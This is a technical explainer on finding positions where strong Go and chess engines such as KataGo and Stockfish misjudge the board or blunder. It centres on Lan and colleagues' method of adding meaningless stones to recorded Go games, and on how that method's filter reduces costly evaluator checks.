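# Searching for Positions That Defeat Strong Game-Playing Agents When Checking Each One Is Expensive

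## Game agents, reference evaluators and the cost of checking a position

Chess and Go programs have played better than any human for years, but people have still found positions in which they pick a losing move or badly misjudge who is ahead. An adversarial position is a legal position, found by deliberate search, in which a program errs although it generally plays well. The program being tested is the target agent. To confirm an error, the searcher checks the position with a reference evaluator, which is slower and more trusted than the target agent. These checks take up most of the search time. A computer can generate millions of candidate positions, but each check takes minutes, so the searcher has to choose which positions to check.

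### How the engines choose a move

Strong programs for these games combine a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores a position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Modern engines differ mainly in how much computation they use for each function.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses a lot of computation to evaluate positions. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts from random settings and learns from games against itself. Training moves the value towards the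 actual results and the policy towards the moves that the search favoured. AlphaZero is no longer current, and DeepMind never released its code. Its open descendants are KataGo in Go and Leela Chess Zero in chess. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero had far surpassed AlphaZero's original strength by 2021.

The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position, walks down the tree of positions already examined, adds one new position at the end, and feeds the network's value for it back into the averages along the path. At every step of the walk the search takes the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's formula:

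score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value found so far below the move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of simulations already sent through it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

The formula also shows that such a search can neglect moves to which the policy gives a low probability. Suppose one move has received every simulation so far and its value has held steady. Under Wu's settings, which mark an untried move down by up to 0.2, a move with a policy probability of 1 per cent gets its first simulation after about 500 others. At 0.1 per cent, it gets its first after about 35,000. If that move is the only winning one, a search of ordinary length may never try it. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust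 to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about Go engines, noting that the efficiency of the search collapses when the policy is wrong at the root.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, takes the opposite approach and evaluates enormous numbers of positions, using little compute on each. Its search is based on minimax, in which each side picks the reply that is best for itself and the resulting values pass back up the tree. Alpha-beta search gives the same result as minimax with less work, because it skips any branch that one of the players would certainly avoid. Even so, the Stockfish project's FAQ explains that a search that considered every move would stall at about depth 8 or 10. Depth counts half-moves, so a checkmate in five moves needs depth 9. Stockfish therefore prunes unpromising branches, searches doubtful ones to less depth and extends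 important ones. At high depths it considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move, so reaching depth 50 takes about 640 million positions. This selective search can miss short checkmates that plain minimax would have found much earlier.

Stockfish evaluates the position at the end of each branch with a small neural network, which the project adopted in 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network is fast because the program has to update only parts of it after a typical move. One evaluation takes less than a microsecond. In the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, report that it examines over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

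An agent's thinking budget is the amount of computation it spends on one position. This is measured in simulations (also called visits or nodes) for guided tree search, and usually in search depth for Stockfish.

### Average strength and the worst position

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected match scores. According to the Stockfish announcement, version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 in the project's own tests. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56 per cent. People cannot usefully be placed on this scale, because a person would have to play Stockfish long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins.

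Even so, Stockfish lost 23 of the 100 games in the final of the top engine championship that ended in April 2026, while beating its challenger 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A loss doesn't necessarily mean the engine blundered, because engine matches often start from openings that favour one side, to reduce draws. But neither the rating nor the match score can show whether an engine plays a particular position correctly, because both are averages over games.

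An engine's average results can hide weaknesses in particular positions. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, access to tables of perfect play for every endgame with up to six pieces gained version 15 (2022) only 2.7 Elo points, which raises the expected score from 50 to 50.4 per cent. That small gain could mean that the engine seldom erred in such endings, or that its errors seldom changed the result. The notes for version 19 give a more direct example. The engine had carried a second, smaller network since version 16.1, and the developers removed it because it underperformed in some positions. Stockfish won repeated championships while it had this weakness.

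Ratings also average over only the positions that arise when both engines play to win, which are a small fraction of the legal positions, whereas a search for failures can examine any of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals without any search. It also describes opponents that were trained specifically to defeat KataGo and succeeded.

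A human expert cannot reliably mark a superhuman engine's bad moves, because the expert is the weaker player. When a grandmaster and Stockfish disagree about a quiet middlegame move, Stockfish is probably right. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because a test needs a source of right answers and here nobody has one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that people can score a superhuman engine over whole games, since anyone can see who won, but they cannot determine whether its individual moves are right.

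### The available judges

A query is one request to judge one position. Queries to the target agent and to the reference evaluator need to be counted separately, because the compute they take can differ by orders of magnitude.

The usual choice of evaluator is a stronger engine. Lan and colleagues, who attacked Go programs by adding one or two irrelevant stones to the board, used KataGo with 800 simulations as the "examiner". Tang and colleagues needed evaluations for over half a million chess positions and used Stockfish 17 as "ground truth", at depth 20 with a limit of 300 seconds per evaluation. They lost about 1 per cent of their labels, partly to illegal positions and partly because Stockfish does not always return the same answer when it runs on several processor threads. A more serious worry is that a strong engine can make the same mistake as the target. The examiner in Go relied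 on a network of the same kind as its targets, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it too can commit low-level errors on the altered boards. Using an engine from a different family does not fully solve the problem. The developers of Stockfish 19 used a Leela network to rescore the engine's training positions, so agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained engines would be.

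Another option is to give the same engine more time. Maharaj and colleagues tried this on Plaskett's puzzle, a 1970 chess composition with a solution of about fifteen moves. At depth 30, after 77 seconds, Stockfish 14 scored the position at −2.84, clearly lost for White, and its top five moves did not include the winning one. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it had found the move and scored the position at +3.99. At that rate, checking a thousand positions would take twelve and a half days. (The runs wasted effort by asking for the five best moves at once, and Stockfish has had five major releases since, so the timings are out of date.) Leela did worse on a corrected version of the puzzle. After 60 million nodes it still chose the wrong move, having spent 7.4 per cent of its search on the right one. Longer searches remove errors caused by shallow search, but errors caused by a bad policy can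 persist for a very long time.

For chess endings with few pieces, exact tables give the true result under perfect play. A lookup takes almost no time once the files are on disk, though the larger sets fill terabytes. Nearly all positions that people care about have too many pieces for the tables to cover.

Where no engine is clearly better than the target, as in simulated football, a searcher can have other players take over from the same situation and compare their results with the target's. This comparison estimates regret, which is how much better another policy would have done than the target agent. Each query then requires playing out games, whose results vary by chance. With 100 games and a win rate near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 games. The comparison can also miss a failure if none of the other players finds the good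 plan that the target overlooked.

Human experts are slow and reliable only for gross errors. Lan and colleagues remark that people often cannot tell who is ahead in complicated Go positions. A study that counts only the mistakes people can confirm will therefore find mostly simple ones. Its designers may want this, because a blunder that a beginner can see is hard to dispute.

The last method is a consistency check, which compares the agent's answers on related positions whose true values must agree, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If White and Black swap their whole set-ups, along with the right to move, the player to move has the same chances as before. An engine that scores the two boards very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Fluri and colleagues generalize this to any inputs in a relation P whose true answers must stand in a relation Q. If the outputs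 for those inputs violate Q, at least one is wrong. They class the method as a kind of metamorphic testing, a standard way to test software when no oracle is available to give the correct output. Each check takes two or more queries to the target and none to an evaluator. But it does not reveal which answer is wrong, and an engine that makes the same mistake on both boards passes.

### The task and its budget

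The search task is to find as many true failures as possible in a set X of allowed positions, using at most B queries to the reference evaluator. X could be, for example, all positions one stone away from those in a collection of real games. V(x) is the true value of position x to the player to move, and W(x) is the true value to the same player after the target's chosen move. The target fails at x if V(x) − W(x) is at least some threshold, such as half a win. For errors of evaluation, the criterion compares the value the target assigns to x with V(x) instead.

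The searcher never sees the true V or W, only the evaluator's estimates of them. A search for large disagreements between two engines will therefore turn up the evaluator's mistakes along with the target's. A false alarm is a position reported as a failure in which the target was right, or wrong by too little to matter.

In the Go experiments, getting an answer from the target's network takes one network call, while getting one from the evaluator takes a search of 800 calls. Suppose there is computing time for 80,000 calls, and the target fails in one position out of every 10,000. Sending random positions to the evaluator allows 100 checks, with an expected yield of 0.01 failures. Now suppose half the calls go to the target's network alone. It scans 40,000 positions, about four of which are failures, and the remaining calls allow 50 checks. A filter, meaning a test that takes little computation,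 raises the yield from 0.01 to about 4 if it places those four among the 50 most suspicious positions. A useless filter does slightly worse than no filter, because the scanning has used half the computing time.

The compute gap between the examiner and the target narrows as the target runs more simulations. If the target runs 50 simulations per position, an examiner that runs 800 uses only 16 times as much compute per position, but the compute needed for a scan of the same size increases 50-fold.

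A count of failures found within the budget does not show whether each reported error is real or the evaluator's mistake, whether it persists when the target gets a larger thinking budget, or whether it can arise in play. The answers can differ for the same position, as with Plaskett's puzzle. Stockfish 14 was wrong at depth 30, since White does have a win, but the error was gone by depth 39. The position was composed, so it is weak evidence of how often Stockfish would go wrong in a game. Lan and colleagues could identify Go boards with added stones on which the engines failed, but they had no systematic method of steering an engine into one, so it remains open whether these failures can arise in play.

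## Go with two added stones: defining a failure and sparing the evaluator

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Players capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and they may pass instead of playing. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Many legal moves achieve nothing, such as placing a stone deep inside an area that one side already controls. Lan and colleagues used such moves to search for failures. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and looked for cases where a program that had judged the original position correctly made a serious mistake on the altered one.

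One example from Lan and colleagues comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. KataGo, running 50 simulations, correctly chose to play Black at E1 and capture a group of white stones. The researchers then added one stone at B19, on the top edge, and another at P1, on the bottom edge. With these stones added, KataGo played E11, which saved four black stones but gave up the much larger capture.

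Starting from a known position saves evaluator queries, because one evaluation of the original holds for thousands of variants if the added stones change nothing. The rules of Go don't guarantee that an extra stone is harmless, whereas the rules of chess do guarantee this for swapping the two sides. Lan and colleagues therefore needed their evaluator, KataGo with 800 simulations, to check that the added stones changed nothing as well as to confirm the mistakes.

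### Choosing stones that change nothing

The original position is s and the altered one is s'. V(s) is now only the evaluator's estimate of the true value, expressed as the win rate of the player to move, from 0 to 1, and v(s) is the target's estimate of the same thing. Adding 1 to a value on the scale from −1 to +1 and halving the result gives a win rate.

Lan and colleagues represent a position by the list of moves that led to it. A variant is the same list with two more moves at the end. In the one-stone attack, one of the two extra moves is a pass, so a single stone appears and the turn comes back to the same player. In the two-stone attack, each side adds a stone. A variant belongs to the search space only if it meets four conditions:

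1. The same player is to move in s and s'.
2. The evaluator's win rates for the two positions are close: |V(s) − V(s')| ≤ 0.1.
3. Each added stone, taken alone, is worth no more than a pass: |V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1. Here F(s, a) is the position after someone adds stone a and the turn returns to the original player. If the stone has that player's colour, the opponent passes after it. If it has the other colour, the player passes first.
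4. Each added stone lies inside settled territory.

The second and third conditions are equivalent for a single stone but differ for two. A black stone that rescues one group and a white stone that kills another could cancel out and leave the win rate unchanged, but a person looking at the board would see two important moves. The third condition excludes such pairs. The second is still necessary because two stones that are worthless separately may matter together.

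The fourth condition is based on how Go programs count the score. As Wu describes it, a player scores one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player gets a fixed bonus, typically 7.5. The American Go Association notes in the explanation of its rules that under this method, area counting, a stone of either colour played into either side's territory leaves the final score unchanged. Under the other common method, territory counting, a player loses a point for each such stone. The equivalence is strict only once the game is over. Before then, a stone inside enemy territory may create a threat that the opponent has to answer, so Lan and colleagues still had the evaluator test each one.

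The search finds settled territory using an output that KataGo's network already has, which predicts who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Wu trained the network to make this prediction because the extra task made learning more efficient. The search uses a scale from −1 (certainly White's) to +1 (certainly Black's) and accepts only points with predictions below −0.8 or above +0.8.

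The territory condition makes failures harder to find but reduces the number of evaluator queries. When Lan and colleagues repeated their policy attacks on the final games of the LG Cup, a world championship, without this condition, the average number of evaluator queries rose from 686 to 4,832, although the number of target queries fell from 295,151 to 199,201. They suggest that stones in settled areas have more stable effects, so a jump in the target's output is more likely to come from a mistake by the target than from a real change in the position.

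They call a stone "meaningless" based on its effect on the win rate, not on points. One stone in their collection captures an enemy stone but still counts as meaningless because the gain is too small to affect who wins. In a nearly decided game, even a stone worth several points can qualify.

The variant also changes the move history that the program receives as input. AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 grids describing the latest eight positions, and later programs read recent history in a similar way. In a variant, the two most recent moves are the pointless ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects that this input is unrealistic, since the history implies that the target has just chosen a seemingly poor move. It adds that an attacker who could force the target's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection is sound for games, because a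 program that would never play the pointless stone will never choose to enter the variant. It does not affect the narrower finding that the program misjudges a legal position which a person can handle. Anyone who loads a position into a Go program for analysis may give it a board and a history that the program would not have produced.

### What counts as a failure

Lan and colleagues distinguish mistakes of judgement from mistakes of choice. A value attack looks for variants in which the target misjudges who is winning. It succeeds if

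|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s') − V(s')| ≥ τ

where τ is the error threshold, which they set at 0.5 or 0.7 in their main experiments. The first inequality requires the target to have been right about the original position, so that a position it finds hard anyway does not count. They chose the 0.15, together with the 0.1 for equivalence, after trying several values, because this pair gave examples that people found easier to understand.

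An error above 0.5 always means that the target has picked the wrong winner, because two win rates on the same side of 0.5 cannot differ by more than 0.5. But a target can also pick the wrong winner with a smaller error. If it gives 0.40 where the evaluator gives 0.62, the error is only 0.22 and the search ignores it. At the higher threshold, the search cannot succeed in balanced positions, because no win rate from 0 to 1 is as much as 0.7 away from a V(s') between 0.3 and 0.7. The criterion therefore selects gross errors in fairly clear positions. This suits a study in which people are meant to check the results, but a count of such errors gives little information about how the program judges close games.

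A policy attack looks for bad moves. Comparing the target's move before and after the change would not be enough, since many positions have several good moves and a switch between two of them is no mistake. The test has to measure what the new move costs. Let a be the target's preferred move in s and a' its preferred move in s', and let Q(s, a) be the evaluator's win rate for the player who makes move a in s. The basic criterion is

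|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s', a') − V(s')| ≥ τ

so the original move has to be about as good as the best one, and the new move has to throw away at least τ of the win rate.

A person may still be unable to see that a' is bad, because the evaluator plays far better than the person does. Lan and colleagues noticed that people could usually tell once they had the original move a to compare it with. They therefore added two restrictions:

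- The old move is still good in the new position: |Q(s', a) − V(s')| ≤ 0.1.
- The new move was already bad in the old position: |Q(s, a') − V(s)| ≥ τ.

Together these mean that a is right and a' is wrong on both boards. Someone checking the result can study the original game position, see that a matters more than a', confirm that the extra stones are irrelevant, and conclude that the target has blundered. In the KataGo example, the checker has to see only that capturing the white group at E1 is worth more than saving four stones at E11. (The pseudocode for this attack uses 0.15 in the first restriction, where the text has 0.1. The difference is small, but it affects which borderline cases a replication would count.)

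The restrictions also discard some real failures. If an added stone turns a' from a good move into a terrible one and the target still plays it, the target has blundered by missing something the stone changed. This case fails the second restriction.

### A hint for the evaluator

The stones that mislead the target may also mislead the evaluator. The evaluator's 800 simulations offer limited protection because, under the assumptions used earlier for Wu's search formula, they never try a move to which the policy assigns a probability below about 0.8 per cent.

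Lan and colleagues respond by giving the evaluator a hint. They take the move that it judged best in the original position, a*, play it on the altered board, and have the evaluator judge the result. The opponent is then to move, so they subtract the answer from 1 to get the win rate of the original player. The corrected value of the variant is the larger of the two estimates:

V(s') = max( unaided estimate of s', 1 − estimate of s' after a* )

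Suppose that V(s) = 0.62 and the stones change nothing, so the true win rate of s' is also about 0.62. The target's estimate is 0.05, and the evaluator's is 0.15 because its search misses the same move. Without the hint, the search would reject this variant and lose a real failure, because 0.15 is far from 0.62 and the two boards do not appear equivalent. With the hint, the evaluator is run on the position after a* and estimates the opponent's win rate at 0.39. The corrected value is 0.61, so the boards count as equivalent and the target's error is 0.56. The hint can therefore let the search find failures in KataGo even when KataGo is also the evaluator.

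The formula takes a maximum, so the hint can only raise the estimate. This helps when the evaluator undervalues the altered position because it has missed a move that was good before, but not when it overvalues the position. For example, an added stone might let the opponent capture a large group, reducing the true win rate to 0.10, while the evaluator misses the capture and still estimates 0.62. If the target accounts for the capture and correctly gives 0.10, the search records an error of 0.52, which is a false alarm.

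Some underestimates also survive. The added stone may create a new best move that the evaluator misses and a* does not reveal, or the evaluator may consider a* but misjudge the position that follows. Lan and colleagues point out that one could supply more hints, including whole sequences of moves that made sense in the original position. However, each hint requires evaluating another board, and each extra term in the maximum makes it more likely that noise pushes the result too high. Hints recover failures that the evaluator would have missed, but finding and removing false alarms requires a different judge or a person.

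### One stored evaluation screens every variant

If every position in a recorded game of about 300 moves had 45 worthless stones of each colour, the game would yield about 600,000 variants, one for each pair of stones. This is roughly the average search space that Lan and colleagues report per game. Their figure already excludes positions in which the evaluator's bare network and its full search differ by more than 0.1. Running 800 simulations on each variant would take about 480 million network calls, whereas the target's network needs only one call per variant.

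The filter exploits this difference. A successful value attack has to satisfy two conditions that involve V(s'), the expensive number. The target's error must be large, |v(s') − V(s')| ≥ τ, and the boards must be equivalent, |V(s) − V(s')| ≤ ε, where ε is the equivalence threshold of 0.1. The triangle inequality says that the direct distance between two numbers is at least the difference between their distances to any third number. Here it gives

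|v(s') − V(s)| ≥ |v(s') − V(s')| − |V(s) − V(s')| ≥ τ − ε

The left-hand side no longer contains V(s'). Its only evaluator result is V(s), which the search computes once for the original position and stores. For each variant, the search then gets v(s') from the target and compares it with the stored V(s). If the difference is less than τ − ε, the variant cannot succeed, whatever V(s') is.

If V(s) = 0.62, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the filter requires a difference of at least 0.4, so v(s') must be 0.22 or less. (The other possibility, 1.02 or more, cannot occur.) If the target's value is 0.30, it appears to favor the other player, but the search can discard the variant at once. An equivalent board has a V(s') of at most 0.72, so the error could not exceed 0.42, which is below τ.

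Now suppose the target outputs 0.20. This differs from the stored value of 0.62 by 0.42, so the variant passes the filter and the search runs the evaluator, which returns V(s') = 0.60. The boards are equivalent, since their values differ by 0.02, but the target's error is 0.40 and the variant fails the full check. If the target had output 0.05, the difference from the stored value would have been 0.57. With the same evaluator result, the error would have been 0.55 and the attack would have succeeded.

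When v(s') is below 0.02, we know in advance that the error on any equivalent board exceeds 0.5, because V(s') is at least 0.52 on every such board. The evaluator still has to confirm that the board is equivalent, because a very low v(s') may be correct if the added stones have ruined the position.

The filter never discards a variant that would have passed the full check, so the search loses no value attacks by using it. This guarantee covers attacks only as the evaluator would have scored them, including its mistakes, and it requires the filter and the final check to use the same stored V(s). Unlike the learned filters that other searches use to choose their queries, this one needs no training data. It removes fewer variants as the definition of equivalence loosens. With ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1, every variant in the example above with v(s') up to 0.42 would go to the evaluator.

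Lan and colleagues found that the filter removed more than 99 per cent of the variants. It removed so many because a worthless stone rarely shifts the network's win rate by 0.4 or more. The same inequality would save very little work if the target's output varied at random.

Policy attacks need a different filter because the target's move can't be compared numerically with V(s). The search checks whether the target's new move a' would have been a blunder in the original position, |Q(s, a') − V(s)| ≥ τ. This is the second of the two restrictions that Lan and colleagues added for human checkers, so it too removes nothing that could have counted as a success. The check requires evaluating the original board after a', but the target plays only a few different moves across thousands of variants, so a program that stores the results needs one evaluation per distinct move. In most variants the target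 presumably keeps its old move, which is already known to be good.

### Searching the game from the end

The filter reduces the computation needed to test variants, but the search must first identify which stones are worthless. Testing about 150 possible moves in each of 300 positions, with 800 simulations per move, would take 36 million network calls per game.

Lan and colleagues reduce this by starting at the final position and working back towards the opening. Territory becomes more settled as a game goes on. If a stone still gains something late in the game, the point it occupies was probably open earlier, so the stone would have gained something then too. Once the search marks a stone as meaningful in one position, it can assume the same for all earlier positions.

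They support this with a short proof. Let s_t be the position after t moves, with Black to move, and let b be a black stone that raises Black's win rate there. Write s_t + b for the position with the stone added. The proof assumes that:

- the order of the moves does not affect the position they lead to;
- an extra stone never lowers the win rate of its own colour;
- the move actually played from s_{t−1} to s_t was the best one, both in s_{t−1} and in s_{t−1} + b.

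Writing W for Black's win rate, the argument runs

W(s_{t−1}) = W(s_t) < W(s_t + b) = W(s_{t−1} + b)

The first equality holds because playing the best move leaves the value of a position unchanged. The inequality is the starting assumption that b helps Black at s_t. The last equality assumes that the move played is still the best one when b is already on the board, and that order does not matter. So b also helps Black one move earlier, and repeating the step extends the result back through the game.

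Lan and colleagues say that the assumptions hold in most positions, but each has exceptions. Captures and Go's ban on immediately repeating a position can make the order of moves matter. A stone can hurt its own side by filling a space that a group needs to survive. Many moves in human games are not the best ones.

The second half of the best-move assumption is the most doubtful, because it can fail even when both sides play perfectly. Suppose White threatens a safe black group, and Black has to answer at a certain point inside Black's own territory. Right after the threat, a free black stone at that point is valuable because Black can play elsewhere instead of answering. One move earlier, before the threat, the same stone may have been worth nothing. With the stone already in place, White would not have made the threat, so the recorded move is not White's best on that board. The search would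 wrongly mark the stone as meaningful in the earlier positions and leave out every variant that contains it.

These errors shrink the search space, so they cause missed failures rather than false alarms. In this respect, the reported success rates are lower bounds.

Working backwards also affects which failures the search reports. Lan and colleagues count a game as successfully attacked once they find one adversarial position, and the search then stops, so the reported position is the latest in the game at which the attack worked. By then more of the board is settled, which leaves more places for worthless stones. The collection shows how many games contain at least one failure, but not how many failures each game contains or where they occur.

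### The three algorithms

Lan and colleagues run the one-stone attack on the whole game first and try two stones only if it fails. Their three pieces of pseudocode describe the two-stone versions of the procedure.

Algorithm 1 is the value attack. For each position, from last to first, it does the following:

1. Get V(s) from the evaluator and v(s) from the target. If they differ by more than 0.15, skip the position.
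2. Call Algorithm 3 for two lists of worthless stones, one for each colour.
3. For every pair made of one stone from each list, build s' and ask the target for v(s').
4. If |v(s') − V(s)| is below τ − ε, go on to the next pair.
5. Otherwise have the evaluator judge s'. If the target's error is at least τ and the boards are equivalent, return s' and stop.

Algorithm 2, the policy attack, uses the same loop. It skips a position if the target's move there is already poor. It also skips a position if V(s) is below τ, because a player with a win rate of 0.3 cannot lose 0.5 through a bad move. For each pair of stones, it finds the target's new move and checks whether that move would have been a blunder on the original board. It runs the evaluator on the altered board only if the move passes this check. On the altered board, the new move must be bad, the old move must still be good, and the position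 must be equivalent to the original.

Algorithm 3 finds the worthless stones. It keeps a list of meaningful stones that carries over from each position to the one before it. In each position, it first gets the evaluator's best move and the value of the board after that move. It then goes through the possible stones of both colours inside settled territory. For each one, it adds the stone, returns the turn to the original player, plays the best move, and takes a "quick value" of the result. The pseudocode does not define "quick value", but it is probably the output of the evaluator's network without search. Playing the best move before comparing the boards applies the hint at this stage too.

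The evaluator runs a full search only if the quick value contradicts the list, either because a listed stone now appears to make no difference or because an unlisted stone appears to matter. After the search, the evaluator may remove the listed stone or add the unlisted one. Every stone that is not on the list at the end becomes a candidate.

Algorithm 3 is more careful than the rule in the main text, under which a meaningful stone needs no further checks in earlier positions. It rechecks the stone in those positions, so it can correct the mistake in the example of White's threat, provided that the quick value shows the stone to be worthless before the threat. But it also accepts an unlisted stone as a candidate without any full search if the stone's quick value looks normal, a weakness that isn't apparent from the simple rule. In a two-stone attack, the evaluator later checks the pair together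 but may never check each stone alone. Two stones that matter but cancel each other out could therefore get through if the bare network undervalues both. This is one reason to have people look at the stones as well as the moves, as Lan and colleagues did with a sample.

### Calculating the speedup

Lan and colleagues compare their method with a brute-force search in which the evaluator judges every variant that the target has judged. They measure cost in network calls, counting one for each target query and 800 for each evaluator query:

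speedup ≈ (target queries × 800) / (target queries + evaluator queries × 800)

For policy attacks on KataGo's network with τ = 0.7, the hardest setting in the main comparison, the search made an average of 231,895 target queries and 707 evaluator queries. Each evaluator query takes 800 calls, so brute force would take 231,895 × 800, or about 185.5 million calls. The filtered search takes 231,895 + (707 × 800) = 797,495 calls, fewer by a factor of about 232.

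The evaluator still accounts for 71 per cent of the computation, although it processes only one board for every 328 that the target processes. Halving the number of evaluator queries would raise the speedup to about 360. Removing them altogether would raise it to 800, the maximum for any filter that queries the target on every variant. A larger speedup would require avoiding some of the target queries as well.

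The speedup is smaller when failures are common. CGI, another open-source Go program, has a value network so easy to mislead that the search needed only about 40 target queries at τ = 0.5. The speedup was only 14-fold because the evaluator has to check the original position and the successful variant even when the search is short.

The formula seems to leave out the evaluator queries used to find the worthless stones. For CGI the average was 2 evaluator queries per attack, but under the pseudocode even an immediate success takes at least three: one for the original position, one for the board after its best move, and one for the variant. Every thousand full searches used to sort stones would add 800,000 network calls, about as many as the formula counts in total for KataGo. There is a reasonable case for leaving these searches out when comparing attacks on several programs, because whether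 a stone is worthless depends on the evaluator and not on the target. One pass through a game can therefore serve all four programs that Lan and colleagues attacked. Testing a single program on new games would require all of these searches for that program alone.

The formula also assumes that the target answers from its network alone. If the target runs k simulations per position, the ceiling falls from 800 to 800/k.

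## Go with two added stones: success rates, cost and human checks

Lan and colleagues attacked four open-source Go programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. KataGo is by far the strongest. It won more than 99 per cent of its games against Leela Zero when both ran 800 simulations per move. Leela Zero is stronger than ELF OpenGo and CGI, which are about equal. The reference evaluator used KataGo's 40-block network (the number of blocks indicates its size).

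The main experiments used 99 recorded games from five sources. In 19 of them, AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The other four sets had 20 games each: AlphaGo Zero against its predecessor AlphaGo Master, Master against human champions, finals of the LG Cup, and finals of the Asian TV Cup, where players have much less time to think. A sixth set, from the online server Fox, represented amateurs.

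### Bare networks

Most experiments attacked the networks playing without search, because testing a program that searches takes far longer. The table gives the results at the lower error threshold, τ = 0.5, averaged over the game sets. A success means the attack found at least one failure in a game.

| Attack | Program | Success, one stone | Success, up to two stones | Target queries | Evaluator queries |
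|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | KataGo | 99% | 100% | 6,152 | 68 |
| Value | Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 37,533 | 182 |
| Value | ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 11,108 | 108 |
| Value | CGI | 100% | 100% | 40 | 2 |
| Policy | KataGo | 70% | 92% | 128,228 | 666 |
| Policy | Leela Zero | 92% | 97% | 17,218 | 118 |
| Policy | ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% | 16,387 | 113 |
| Policy | CGI | 87% | 96% | 16,495 | 103 |

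At τ = 0.7, two-stone success ranged from 84 to 100 per cent for value attacks and from 82 to 93 per cent for policy attacks. Lan and colleagues also tried τ = 0.9 on KataGo. At that threshold, a value attack succeeds only if the network rates a nearly certain win as a nearly certain loss, or the reverse, and a policy attack succeeds only if the network plays a move that throws away a nearly certain win. The value attack succeeded in 62 per cent of games and the policy attack in 48 per cent.

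These rates are high partly because each game offers about 600,000 variants and the attack needs only one failure among them to succeed. The number of target queries is more informative because it indicates how rare the failures are. If a fraction p of the variants were failures and the search tried them in random order, it would need about 1/p queries to find one. The two-stone value attack has a 100 per cent success rate against three of the programs, but the search needed 40 queries for CGI and 11,108 for ELF OpenGo.

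The query count is a rough measure. The search starts at the end of the game, so a low count may only mean that a program makes mistakes on nearly finished boards. Variants that share a misleading stone also tend to fail together. If the averages include unsuccessful searches, a small share of games can account for much of each average. The policy attack on KataGo at τ = 0.7 failed in 18 per cent of games. With up to 600,000 queries each, those games could contribute over 100,000 to the average of 231,895.

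Lan and colleagues rank the programs' robustness using both success rates and query counts. For policy attacks, the ranking matches playing strength: KataGo is well ahead, followed by Leela Zero, with ELF OpenGo and CGI behind them. For value attacks, Leela Zero is the most robust, followed by ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI. They call this mismatch interesting but don't explain it.

One likely reason is that a program wins games by choosing good moves, which only requires ranking them correctly. If an added stone lowers the network's estimated win rate by 0.5 after every possible move, the ranking stays the same and the program plays as well as before, but this still counts as a gross failure under the value attack. A program also loses few games by misjudging boards where the game is almost over, and CGI's 40 queries suggest that its failures are mostly of this kind.

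The set-up may also have made KataGo look worse than it is. The search space excludes positions that the evaluator's own bare network misjudged. If the KataGo under attack used the same network, it judged every remaining position correctly, so the search skipped none. Leela Zero's network would misjudge some of these positions, and the search skips those, so it has fewer chances to find an error by Leela Zero.

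### One-sided games

Success rates varied less between game sets than one might expect. Averaged over the four programs at τ = 0.7, the two-stone policy attack succeeded in 96 per cent of LG Cup finals, 87 per cent of amateur games, 82 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and 80 per cent of Master's games against human champions, the lowest rate. The value attack was also least successful on Master's games, at 81 per cent.

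Master had played human champions 60 times without a loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that games between such unequal players are harder to attack because the winner is obvious. To test this, they had the 40-block KataGo, with 800 simulations, play a smaller 20-block version with varying numbers of simulations, 20 games at each setting. When the smaller version had only 5 simulations, the one-stone policy attack on KataGo's network failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the weaker player got more simulations.

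This probably reflects the definition of a failure more than the quality of the moves. A player who is 60 points ahead can lose a 20-point group and still be almost certain to win. The win rate hardly changes, so the blunder does not count as a failure. More moves in such games would count as failures if the definition were based on points.

### When the target also searches

People normally use Go programs with search, not just the bare network, so Lan and colleagues repeated the attack on KataGo with up to 50 simulations, but only for the 19 self-play games at τ = 0.5. The last column is a new calculation that applies their speedup formula to the policy attack and counts every simulation the target runs.

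| Simulations | Value attack, one / two stones | Policy attack, one / two stones | Policy attack, target queries | Policy attack, evaluator queries | Saving over brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% / 100% | 84% / 100% | 18,347 | 869 | 21-fold |
| 5 | 89% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 3,309 | 1,318 | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 89% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 6,666 | 2,662 | 2.4-fold |
| 25 | 84% / 89% | 79% / 100% | 12,466 | 5,487 | 2.1-fold |
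| 50 | 53% / 58% | 21% / 68% | 89,512 | 41,702 | 1.9-fold |

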